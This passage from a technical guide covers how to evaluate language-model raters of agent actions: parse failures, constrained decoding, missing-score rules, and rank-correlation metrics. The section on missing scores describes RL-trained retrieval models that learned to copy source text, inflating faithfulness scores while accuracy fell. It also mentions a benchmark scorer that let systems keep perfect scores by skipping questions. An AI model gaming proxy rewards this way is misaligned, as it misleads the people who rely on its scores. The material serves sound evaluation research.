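The parsing rate also depends on how strict the parser is. Nguyen and colleagues found some replies with the JSON at the end of a long explanation and others with it inside code-formatting marks. They counted both as failures because neither followed the requested format, though a more lenient parser could have read them. A language model can also repair broken replies, which improved results for Tam and colleagues. Repaired replies do not count towards the usable-reply rate, and they are worth checking in case the model invented a missing score.

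Small failure rates add up when a state needs several calls. If a rater scores eight actions in separate calls and each call succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of a complete set is

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85,$$

so about one state in seven lacks at least one score. Comparing all 28 pairs of eight actions would give a complete set only 57% of the time. To have complete sets for 99% of states, each of eight calls would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

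This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they all occur in the same 2% of states, 98% of sets are complete, but the practitioner has no scores for the states that fail. Listwise rating needs one call per state, so a 98% success rate means 98% of sets are complete, but each failure loses all eight scores.

### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* prevents most format failures by restricting which tokens the model can write. It works as follows:

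1. An engineer writes a schema, such as an object with the fields A, B, C and D, each containing a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Software converts the schema into rules that determine which tokens can follow any partial reply.
3. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
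5. The software picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the reply, and goes back to step 3 until the reply is complete.

For an allowed token $s_t$, the new probability is

$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})}{Z_t},$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the reply so far and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2, and "I" (the start of a sentence) a probability of 0.3. With "I" forbidden, $Z_t$ is 0.7, and the probabilities of "7" and "8" rise to about 0.71 and 0.29.

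Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to prove that constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely, under two conditions. The schema must allow the correct answer, and the prompt and any preceding reasoning must stay the same. The probability of a whole answer $Y^*$ is the product of its token probabilities, so

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1.

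A badly written schema can break the first condition. Suppose the prompt describes a scale from 1 to 10, but the schema allows only one digit. A model that writes "10" as two tokens would begin with "1", and the software would then block the "0". The best action would get the lowest score, even though the reply would pass every format check.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish *format constraints*, which enforce only the structure of a reply, from *validity constraints*, which also exclude impossible answers. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Its reasoning correctly listed o, y, a and a, but it then answered "oya". When a constraint required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 53.6% accuracy on this puzzle with format constraints alone and 71.0% with validity constraints. A schema for a rater can likewise enforce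 completeness, by requiring one field per action, and range, by limiting each score to the scale. A reply can still hit the length limit before its closing bracket, so the usable-reply rate may stay below 100%.

### Valid scores that mean little

Constrained decoding cannot make a number meaningful. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studied small language models, identifies a wrong answer in a valid schema as the concerning case, because a parser cannot detect it. A rater that would otherwise write "I cannot tell from this description" has to produce a digit if the schema allows nothing else. As with a yes-or-no question, a large probability for other words is a warning sign, and here it appears as a low $Z_t$ at the first digit of a score. The schema can also include an "unknown" option. Some checks in *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, return "unknown", and the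 toolkit treats an unparseable verdict as an error.

Scores can also be misleading when the model ignores the written definition of the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while keeping the descriptions of good and bad answers. All seven models tested sometimes followed the usual direction of the numbers instead of the descriptions, some much more than others. Averaging ratings from the original and reversed scales greatly reduced the problem.

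Another example is the faithfulness score in Ragas, a software library for evaluating AI systems, which measures how far an answer stays within a given source text. As Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* explains, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the source, and a program then calculates the share that are supported. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied this score to 20 answers that a person had labelled by hand, and all 20 got a readable number. But every answer scored below 1, the mark for a fully supported answer, even the five that the person had judged free of unsupported claims. No threshold separated those five from the other 15. Treating any score below 1 as a failure matched the human labels in 15 of 20 cases, but only because it failed every answer and 15 did contain unsupported claims. The score had counted advice, arithmetic and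 even "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

### Whether forced formats harm judgement

Tam and colleagues popularised the worry that requiring a format makes language models reason worse. They compared free text with three ways of getting structured replies: a prompt that asks for a format, a "JSON mode" that enforces it, and a second call that converts a free-text answer. Stricter formats usually led to worse results on reasoning tasks, and parsing errors were not the main cause. On a letter puzzle, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 38 percentage points lower in JSON than in free text, although only 0.15% of its JSON replies failed to parse.

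Some of the loss came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to the letter puzzle, so the reasoning could not help. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

Nguyen and colleagues recount that the software company dottxt criticized these comparisons in 2024, arguing that the constrained and unconstrained conditions were not comparable. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model has less expressive power if its grammar allows only a finite set of answers and leaves no room for reasoning. An engineer can avoid this problem by letting the model reason before the constraint begins.

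*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing from the request. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, although it rose by 2 when the software enforced JSON.

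Nguyen and colleagues then changed only the decoding, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on the four-name letter puzzle. In the last column, the model reasoned in free text and the constraints applied only to the final JSON answer.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no constraint | Reasoning inside JSON, constrained | Free reasoning, constrained answer |
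|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 9.8 | 65.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 43.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 95.7 |

Every model in the table did better with constraints, and four of the five improved further when they could reason in free text first. The very low figures in the first column are partly due to the strict parser, which rejected readable answers that were in the wrong wrapper.

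Enforcing a schema can lower accuracy if it does not match the prompt. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed them to answer only with substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though every permitted word had a clear meaning.

These experiments used mathematics, puzzles and classification, so they give only indirect evidence about rating an agent's actions. It seems safest to let the rater reason in plain text and constrain only the scores at the end. Nguyen and colleagues' version of this design added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply, whereas a separate formatting call nearly doubled the number of tokens.

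### What to do with a missing score

Some calls will fail anyway, and the program needs a rule for them. Suppose an action's true average score is 8.0, a rival's is 7.8, and 5% of the calls for the first action fail at random. The average for the first action then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Resulting average | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 8.0 | A difficult description fails every time |
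| Skip | 8.0 | The remaining cases are unrepresentative |
| Fill with zero | 7.6 | Good actions look worse |
| Fill with the action's own mean | 8.0 | An unusually bad outcome gets an ordinary score |
| Fill with the mean of all actions, here 5.0 | 7.85 | All actions move towards the middle |

Filling in a zero for each unreadable reply ranks the better action below the other one. With these averages, a failure rate of just over 2.5% is enough to reverse the order. The effect also depends on the scale. If scores run from −10 to 0, a zero is the best possible score, and training would push the agent towards situations that the rater cannot score.

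Retrying is usually the best first step. If failures are independent, one retry raises the success rate from 98% to 99.96%, and the chance of getting all eight scores in a set from 85% to 99.7%. But if the program always picks the most likely token, an identical prompt will usually give the same broken reply, so the retry needs some randomness or a reworded prompt.

The rule should also say when to stop retrying. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs in code, keeps the first valid decision from its rater, even if the score is low, and retries only when the output is missing or invalid. Without such a rule, someone could keep asking until the rater gives a score they like.

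Skipping is reasonable if failures are rare and unrelated to quality. The program can skip either the failed action or the whole state. Skipping only the action keeps more data but may remove the best action from the comparison. Skipping the whole state would discard about 15% of states in the example with eight calls.

Whatever rule sets the substitute value, the program should record the failure separately. Many programs mark a missing score as NaN, for "not a number", and an ordinary average that includes a NaN is also NaN. In a bug report from the software company Red Hat, a language model sometimes left out a field that Ragas required. The score became NaN, and the whole evaluation crashed when the program tried to compute a standard deviation. The bug was hard to reproduce because the model's replies varied.

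### Reporting agreement together with coverage

Agreement computed only on readable replies can make a rater look better than it is, because the rater may give unreadable replies most often in the cases it would have scored wrongly. Suppose a rater gives readable replies for 70 of 100 states and picks the same best action as the heuristic reward in 63 of them, for an agreement of 90%. Over all 100 states, agreement could be anywhere from 63%, if the rater would have disagreed with the heuristic on all 30 missing states, to 93%, if it would have agreed on all of them. In general, if a fraction $c$ of the replies are readable and agreement on those is $a$, overall agreement lies between $ca$ and $ca + (1 - c)$.

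Published evaluations have this problem too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark, penalised wrong answers but left unanswered questions out of the total. A system could therefore keep a perfect score by skipping the questions it would get wrong. The revised program counts every question and scores a missing answer as zero.

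*Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of workplace assistants, leaves unscorable answers and errors out of its faithfulness average. The average covers only 20 questions for one version of the system but 100 for the others, and the paper warns against comparing the versions' averages directly. Analyzing only complete cases can be legitimate, as in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which states that it includes only replies that pass strict format validation. Readers still need to know how many replies remain after the exclusions.

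A useful report gives the number of calls, the share of replies that were usable, the agreement on those replies, the possible range of agreement over all cases, and the rule for missing scores. The example output in NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics* includes the mean, the number of scores and the number of NaNs. When comparing two raters, it also helps to compute agreement on the states that both could score, so that skipping harder states doesn't improve either rater's result.

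### Missing scores that depend on the agent's behaviour

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, found that training can greatly increase the share of missing scores. Nagori used reinforcement learning to train language models that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation). The rewards were word-based measures that take little compute. They stood in for the qualities that evaluation tools such as Ragas are meant to score, including how well an answer matches its source.

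Many of the trained models learned to copy the source text. Ragas' faithfulness score returned no value for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. The missing scores were therefore not a random sample, and an average over the scored answers covered much less of these models' output than of the original model's.

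Suppose a copying model averages 0.95 on the 65% of its answers that receive a score, and the original model averages 0.80 on the 95% of its answers that do. If the missing scores could be anything from 0 to 1, the copying model's average over all its answers lies between 0.62 and 0.97, and the original's between 0.76 and 0.81. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the scores which model is more faithful, even though the copying model has the higher average on scored answers.

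Nagori also tested a common remedy, a penalty for badly formatted answers. The experiment compared training with and without the penalty, and with and without a cleaning step, using six matched random seeds. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty, which levelled off at a maximum, and 0.27 with cleaning alone. This may be because, once all of a model's attempts incur the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them, and the model can learn only from the reward for matching the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also found that common defences against copying only moved the problem elsewhere.

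To check whether the answers had got worse, Nagori used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. Counting only answers that a model stated itself, the original model was right 51% of the time, and models trained with the standard procedure averaged 21%. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A rater without the correct answers would still have scored the copied text as highly faithful.

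Copying lowered accuracy most when it replaced the answer. When a model answered first and then copied, its answer was still in the reply. Models that only repeated the question inside marked tags also kept their accuracy. The copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. It also appeared with papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation alone cannot explain it.

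The training reward did not include the Ragas score, so the models were not rewarded for making it fail. The missing values were a side effect of copying. Ragas' *Introduction* says that, in general, a score can be missing because the rater's output is not valid JSON or because the answer is unsuitable for scoring, as "I don't know" may be. Constrained decoding can help with invalid JSON but not with unsuitable answers.

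The share of replies that can be read as scores may change as the agent learns, so a rate measured before training may not last. For example, a language model might give readable scores for 98% of an untrained robot's steps, but for far fewer once the robot has found an unusual way to move. Counting failures separately for each action and at regular points in training reveals such a change, which a single overall rate could hide.

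## Comparing the two rankings with rank correlation

Once every action in a sample of states has both a readable score and a heuristic reward, we can compare the two. Their scales differ (a rater may use whole numbers from 0 to 10, while a reward function may use fractions and penalties), so we usually compare how they order the actions. A rank correlation is 1 if both orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation depends heavily on which states and actions we sample and how we combine the states.

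### Which states, actions and rewards to compare

A sample of easy cases can make a poor rater look excellent. Before training agents to land on the left half of the pad, Yu tested the rater on pairs with one landing on each side, and it picked the left landing 98% of the time. The test did not predict the crashes in the first training runs because it included no pairs of crashes, which make up almost all comparisons early in training.

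Any average also depends on the mix of outcomes in the sample. In Yu's experiment on scoring and ranking, the rankings agreed with the hand-written reward on essentially all pairs in which only one lander crashed, but on only 62% to 66% of pairs in which one lander completed its landing and the other ran out of time. The same rater would have had a higher accuracy on a sample with more crashes.

It therefore helps to sample states from an untrained policy, a half-trained one and a good one, and to report the correlation for each group separately. *Integrating LLMs and Decision Transformers for Language Grounded Generative Quality-Diversity* (Salehi and Doncieux, 2023) is an early example with three stages of training. GPT-4 and five people scored how well 400 paths that a simulated robot took through a maze followed a written instruction, and GPT-4's scores correlated moderately with the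 people's. But Salehi and Doncieux adjusted the prompt by trial and error on scored paths and reported the agreement on the same sample, so agreement on new paths would probably be somewhat lower. Measuring agreement on states set aside until the prompt is final avoids this bias.

If a state has only a few possible actions, it is simplest to rate all of them. Sampling actions from the policy works badly once the policy is confident. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* sampled seven continuations per decision from a well-trained policy in Craftax, an open-world survival game. In 84.9% of decisions, all seven began with the same action. Differences between first actions accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in reward, compared with 40.5% for a weaker policy. A correlation computed on the well-trained policy's data mostly measures whether the rater can spot a lucky run, rather than how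 well it judges actions.

The number of candidates matters because short lists often agree by accident. For a rater that orders $K$ actions at random, Spearman's rho (defined below) has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$:

| Candidates per state | Pairs | Standard deviation of rho by chance | Chance of a perfect match | Standard deviation of the average over 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
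| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.58 | 1 in 24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.38 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.04 |

With four candidates, a rho of 0.8 or more occurs by chance in one state in six, so the result for a single state means very little. An average over a hundred independent states is much steadier. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compared language models' scores with experts' ratings of text, cites small samples as a reason for not computing rho separately for every criterion.

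The reference must also match the question in the prompt. If the prompt asks how well a step sets up the rest of the crossing, the fair comparison is with reward-to-go. Comparing the scores with the immediate reward instead would count the robot's sidestep around the table as an error by the rater.

Reward-to-go takes more work to obtain. It requires taking the action in the simulator, letting a fixed policy continue, adding up the discounted rewards, and repeating this several times because a single run may be lucky. The result depends on the policy, so an action that needs a skilled follow-up will look bad if the policy is weak.

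Giving every candidate continuation the same random events removes some of the luck from the comparison. When *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* did this, the average gap between the best continuation and the mean continuation fell from 0.455 to 0.142, so about 69% of the apparent difference had come from the game's random events.

They also found an easily overlooked error in their reference. Many simulators restart automatically when an episode ends, so rewards from the next episode can get added to the sum. In DoorKey, a navigation task with episodes of about 23 steps, this raised the measured gap between best and mean from about 0.02 to 2.19. They fixed this by setting all rewards after the end of the episode to zero.

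### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b and pairwise accuracy

*Spearman's rho* compares ranks. One replaces each reward and each score by its rank, gives tied values the average of the ranks they share, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If $R_i$ is the rank of action $i$ by reward and $S_i$ its rank by score,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}.$$

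Without ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - S_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. The short version goes wrong when there are ties. If the rater gives every action the same score, the short version always comes out at 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement, while the full formula has a zero in the denominator and rho is undefined.

*Kendall's tau-b* counts pairs of actions. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the rewards and scores put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $P$ the number of all pairs. $T_r$ is the number of pairs with equal rewards and $T_s$ the number with equal scores. Then

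$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_r)(P - T_s)}}.$$

*Pairwise accuracy*, which Yu used to compare scores with rankings, is the share of pairs in the right order, with the rater's ties counting half. If all the rewards are different,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T_s}{P} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C-D}{P}\right).$$

Suppose a state has eight actions, the last of which ends in a collision:

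| Action | Heuristic reward | Rank by reward | Rater's score | Rank by score | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| E | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| H (collision) | −1.0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 16 |

The full formula gives $\rho = 28/\sqrt{42 \times 41} = 0.67$. Of the 28 pairs, 20 have the same order in both columns, 6 have opposite orders, and the rater ties the other 2 (A with C, and D with F). So $\tau_b = 14/\sqrt{28 \times 26} = 0.52$, and the pairwise accuracy is $21/28 = 0.75$.

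The three numbers differ even though they describe the same data, so one paper's rho can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's tau. For moderate agreement, rho is often about one and a half times tau. Pairwise accuracy is easier to convert. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives $(C-D)/P$, which is close to tau-b when there are few ties. In the example, an accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0.50, close to the tau-b of 0.52.

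The collision accounts for 16 of the 27 points of squared rank difference and for 4 of the 6 reversed pairs. The next table shows what happens if we leave it out or change its penalty from −1 to −10. It also includes the *Pearson correlation*, which applies the first formula above to the raw rewards and scores instead of their ranks.

| | All eight actions | Without the collision | Collision penalty of −10 |
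|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.30 | 0.91 | −0.07 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so one extreme value can dominate it. Here a single action lowers it from 0.91 to 0.30, and a larger penalty would push it below zero. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prefers Spearman's rho for language models' scores because it handles outliers and curved relationships better. *TRACE* (2026), which predicts task difficulty to decide where to allocate computation, uses rho because it stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. This property also suits heuristic rewards, whose penalties are often round numbers that an engineer picked.

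But it also means that rho is 0.67 whether the collision scratches the paint or destroys the robot. Scoring a collision 7 out of 10, above four harmless actions, is a serious mistake, but no rank correlation can distinguish it from a similar mistake about something trivial. An evaluation should therefore separately count how often the rater ranks disastrous actions above safe ones.

### What a tie does to the figures

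The treatment of ties can change the conclusion of a comparison. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 evaluate 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies, once by scoring each reply from 0 to 100 and once by choosing between them:

| | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
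| Agreement with the reference, ties count half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The direct choice looks about 6 points better if ties are left out and 20 points better if they are counted as half. The second figure is more relevant if a program has to pick one of the two replies, because it must then break ties at random.

The comparison also needs a rule for ties in the reference, because heuristic rewards often tie, for instance when every step that brings the robot no closer earns zero. Pairwise accuracy usually leaves such pairs out, since neither order is right, but then a rater that correctly treats the two steps as equal gets no credit for it. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic measures of text quality, found the same problem in the existing versions of Kendall's tau. In its example, one measure got 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another got 6 wrong, yet the versions of tau scored the first about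 the same as the second or lower. If many rewards tie, one can count a pair as correct when both rankings tie it, and report the resulting accuracy next to tau-b.

### Why each state needs its own correlation

Suppose that in one state three actions have rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the rater scores them 3, 2 and 1. In another state the rewards are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the scores are 9, 8 and 7. Within each state, the scores reverse the order of the rewards, so rho is −1. An agent that followed the scores would choose the worst action both times. But if we pool all six actions, rho is +0.54, and the Pearson correlation is even higher, at 0.86.

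The pooled figure is positive because the second state is better than the first and the rater's scores reflect that difference. That difference doesn't help an agent choose an action in its current state. Pooling can also make a good rater look bad. If the scores were 7, 8 and 9 in the first state and 1, 2 and 3 in the second, rho would be +1 within each state but −0.54 pooled.

Landesberg describes the problem by splitting each score into two parts,

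$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score in context $x$ (a state, or here a prompt) and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is the amount by which candidate $i$ differs from that average. The reference splits in the same way. A pooled correlation mixes agreement on the averages with agreement on the differences, and a choice between candidates depends only on the differences.

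In a test on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four replies each, GPT-5's scores had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference, so the pooled figure mostly measured agreement about which prompts had good replies. The average tau-b within a prompt was 0.26.

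Reinforcement learning probably has the same problem, possibly a worse one. A lander that is falling fast and upside down has a low reward-to-go whatever it does next, and any rater can tell that state from a gentle descent. A mixture of policies can have a similar effect. Eshuijs and colleagues checked one language model against another using 100 replies from each of eleven trained models in each setting. Some of the agreement they found may come from differences in how badly the trained models behaved, rather than from judging which of two replies to the same message was worse.

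The gap nearly disappears when the rater gives ranks instead of scores. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models rank four proposed experiments in each of 60 research scenarios. The reference was a formula for the information an experiment should yield per unit of cost, much like a heuristic reward. Each model ranked each set four times, with every experiment appearing once in each position, and the researchers averaged the ranks.

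| Rater | Pooled rho | Average rho within a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.588 | 0.594 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.502 | 0.467 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.309 | 0.258 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.262 | 0.252 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.244 | 0.217 |
| Average ranks of all six | 0.566 | 0.545 |

The two columns are close because the ranks 1 to 4 average 2.5 in every scenario, so a model cannot score higher by predicting that one scenario is better than another. Combining the six models did not beat the best single model, which is unsurprising because three of them are much weaker than the rest.

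Arxidin and colleagues also asked 18 people with research experience to compare the experiments. Within a scenario, the people's ranking had an average correlation of 0.73 with the formula's ranking and 0.82 with the combined models' ranking. The people's and models' rankings were closer to each other than either was to the formula's. One reason was that both ranked a proposal with some stated details above a bare name, whereas the formula could rank the bare name higher after a program had filled in the missing details.

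A pooled correlation is still useful because some training methods use the scores to compare states, for example by adding them up along a trajectory. For these methods, the level of the scores matters as well as their order within a state. It makes sense to report both figures and label them clearly.

### Averaging over states

The usual summary is the mean correlation across all states. The correlation is undefined in states where every value on one side is the same, so one has to decide how to handle those states before taking the mean.

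We can reasonably leave a state out of the average if all its heuristic rewards are equal, because its actions have no order to recover. If the rewards differ but the rater gave every action the same score, leaving the state out hides a failure. Suppose a rater has an average rho of 0.5 in 60 states and gives identical scores in 40 others where the heuristic rewards differ. Its average is 0.5 if we drop the 40 and 0.3 if we count each as zero. Counting them as zero is fairer, because an agent relying on those scores would have to choose at random.

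Dropping such states can make a cruder rater look better. *Ties Matter* rounded one measure's scores into a few wide bins, and the measure's average correlation within groups rose by a large margin. But fewer groups had a defined correlation after rounding, so the two averages covered different data.

In the study by Arxidin and colleagues, Yi-1.5-6B gave all four experiments the same average rank in one scenario. The correlation is undefined there, so the model's within-scenario mean covers only the other 59. A model that ranks purely by position would produce this result, since each experiment appeared once in every position. Omitting one scenario hardly changes the mean here, but with a more biased model, the mean would leave out the scenarios where the model had ignored the content.

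A plain average also gives every state the same weight, however much depends on the choice. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* looked at decisions where a language model and the agent's own value-based rule preferred different continuations. The language model's choice earned on average 0.01 less in the third of decisions with the smallest differences in reward, 0.33 less in the middle third, and 1.87 less in the top third. Most of the growth from the middle to the top third reflects the larger differences in reward there. Still, a rater could have a good average correlation because it ranks well in states where the order matters little. Grouping the states by the spread of their rewards and reporting the correlation for each group would reveal this.

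The average needs a confidence interval, and the states are not independent observations. Two states from the same episode, a few steps apart, are nearly the same situation, and a rater that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. A *cluster bootstrap* allows for this by resampling whole episodes:

1. Compute the correlation in each state.
2. Draw episodes at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Keep all the states of each episode drawn, and count them twice if the episode comes up twice.
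3. Average the correlations over the states drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The difference can be large. Take 50 episodes with 20 states each, and suppose the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.4 between states. If the 1,000 states were independent, the interval would be about ±0.025. If the correlations of two states in the same episode themselves have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 states carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the interval is about ±0.054. A claimed difference of 0.04 between two prompts could then easily be chance. (For such a comparison it is better to resample the same episodes for both prompts and compute the interval of the difference, because hard episodes are usually hard for both.)

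The right unit to resample depends on what the observations share. Landesberg resampled prompts, with all their replies, and Yu resampled the moments from which several trajectories continued. Arxidin and colleagues resampled scenarios, but their 60 scenarios come from only 29 published papers, so resampling papers would be more cautious. Resampling episodes cannot show how well the rater would perform on a policy missing from the sample.

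### Language models as raters in a survival game

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* used correlations within each decision to find out what influenced language models' ratings of an agent's options. The agent played Craftax and was no longer being trained. At regular intervals, usually every 50 steps, a program copied the game, ran seven continuations of 20 steps each, and had a language model score them. The game then resumed from the end of the highest-scoring continuation.

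The model read a short description of each continuation. The description covered changes in health and equipment, new achievements, nearby threats and resources, a summary of the actions, and the total reward over the 20 steps. It did not include the estimate from the *critic*, the part of a trained agent that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state.

For every decision in which the scores varied, the researchers computed Spearman's rho between the scores and the reward collected during the 20 steps, and between the scores and the critic's estimate for the state at the end of those steps.

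| Rater | Runs | Decisions | Average rho with reward collected | Average rho with critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 4,958 | 0.546 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 24 | 2,054 | 0.504 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 11 | 2,518 | 0.499 | −0.001 |

These models are old, but all three show the same pattern. The full reward-to-go is roughly $R_{20} + \gamma^{20}V$, where $R_{20}$ is the discounted reward over the 20 steps and $V$ is the critic's estimate. A correlation with that sum would depend on which term differs more between the continuations.

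The correlation of 0.5 is surprisingly low given that the reward was printed in the description. A rater that sorted the continuations by that number would have reached a correlation of 1, so the models' rankings must also have depended on other things.

A further experiment with the smaller Qwen model removed the rewards from the descriptions. Over six paired seeds, the agent's final return in the game was 0.72 points higher without the printed rewards, with a standard error of 0.81, so hiding them made no measurable difference. The average return was 34.25, compared with 32.00 for choosing a continuation at random. Shuffling the descriptions between decisions turned a 7.0% gain over playing without any choice of continuations into a 4.9% loss, so the model was evidently using the content of the descriptions. However, these experiments measured the return in the game, and the correlation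 with reward might well have been different without the printed number.

The near-zero correlation with the critic's estimate has at least two possible explanations. One is that the models may be bad at judging a situation's long-term value. In 48 cases where a model chose a clearly worse continuation, the most common error (40%) was giving too little weight to later achievements, followed by giving too much weight to health and similar statistics (25%). However, GPT-4o categorized these errors, and more than half of them were its own.

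The other explanation is that the critic is a poor reference. Its estimates for the seven continuations can be almost the same, and then their order is mostly noise. In the game, agents guided by GPT-4o collected a diamond in 23% of episodes, compared with 5% for agents guided by the critic together with the reward. Collecting a diamond requires a long chain of tools, so this difference would suggest that GPT-4o's scores contain some information about later reward. But it was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 18 achievements. The audit therefore shows that the scores follow short-term reward to some extent, but not whether they contain anything useful about later reward.

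### Rank correlation as a training reward

Rank correlation can also serve as the reward. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Co-ReAct* to train a language model to write criteria that put an agent's possible next actions in the right order. The agent answers research questions by searching the web and reading pages. The criteria, called a *rubric*, describe what its next action should achieve. In one example, the weights are 0.5 for opening the original source, 0.3 for comparing the method with two named competing methods, and 0.2 for restricting the search to 2024. An action that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

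The training data came from 11,406 research questions and contained 29,866 decision points. For each of them:

1. Three models of different sizes proposed 12 next actions in total, at four levels of randomness. A program removed duplicates and kept four actions that differed as much as possible in wording.
2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each ranked the four actions, which appeared in random order under neutral labels.
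3. A program added up each action's rank positions and sorted the totals into a consensus ranking. It discarded the decision point unless at least two of the three models had returned a readable ranking.
4. The model in training wrote eight different rubrics.
5. A separate language model scored the four actions against each rubric, and sorting the scores gave a second ranking.
6. The reward for a rubric depended mostly on Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

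Kang and colleagues rescaled rho to run from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}.$$

A rubric that reproduces the consensus order gets a reward of 1, a reversed order gets 0, and a random order gets 0.5 on average. With four actions, swapping two neighbours lowers rho to 0.8 and the reward to 0.9. This rank-correlation term made up 75% of the total reward. A further 15% encouraged criteria that each check a single fact, and 10% rewarded the correct format. Rubrics with too much repetition received no reward.

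Ties also need care. A rubric so vague that all four actions satisfy it gives them equal scores. If the program breaks these ties at random, the rubric gets 0.5 on average, which is right because it doesn't distinguish between the actions. If the program instead gave all four actions a shared rank of 2.5 and applied the short formula for rho printed in the paper, the rubric would get 0.75.

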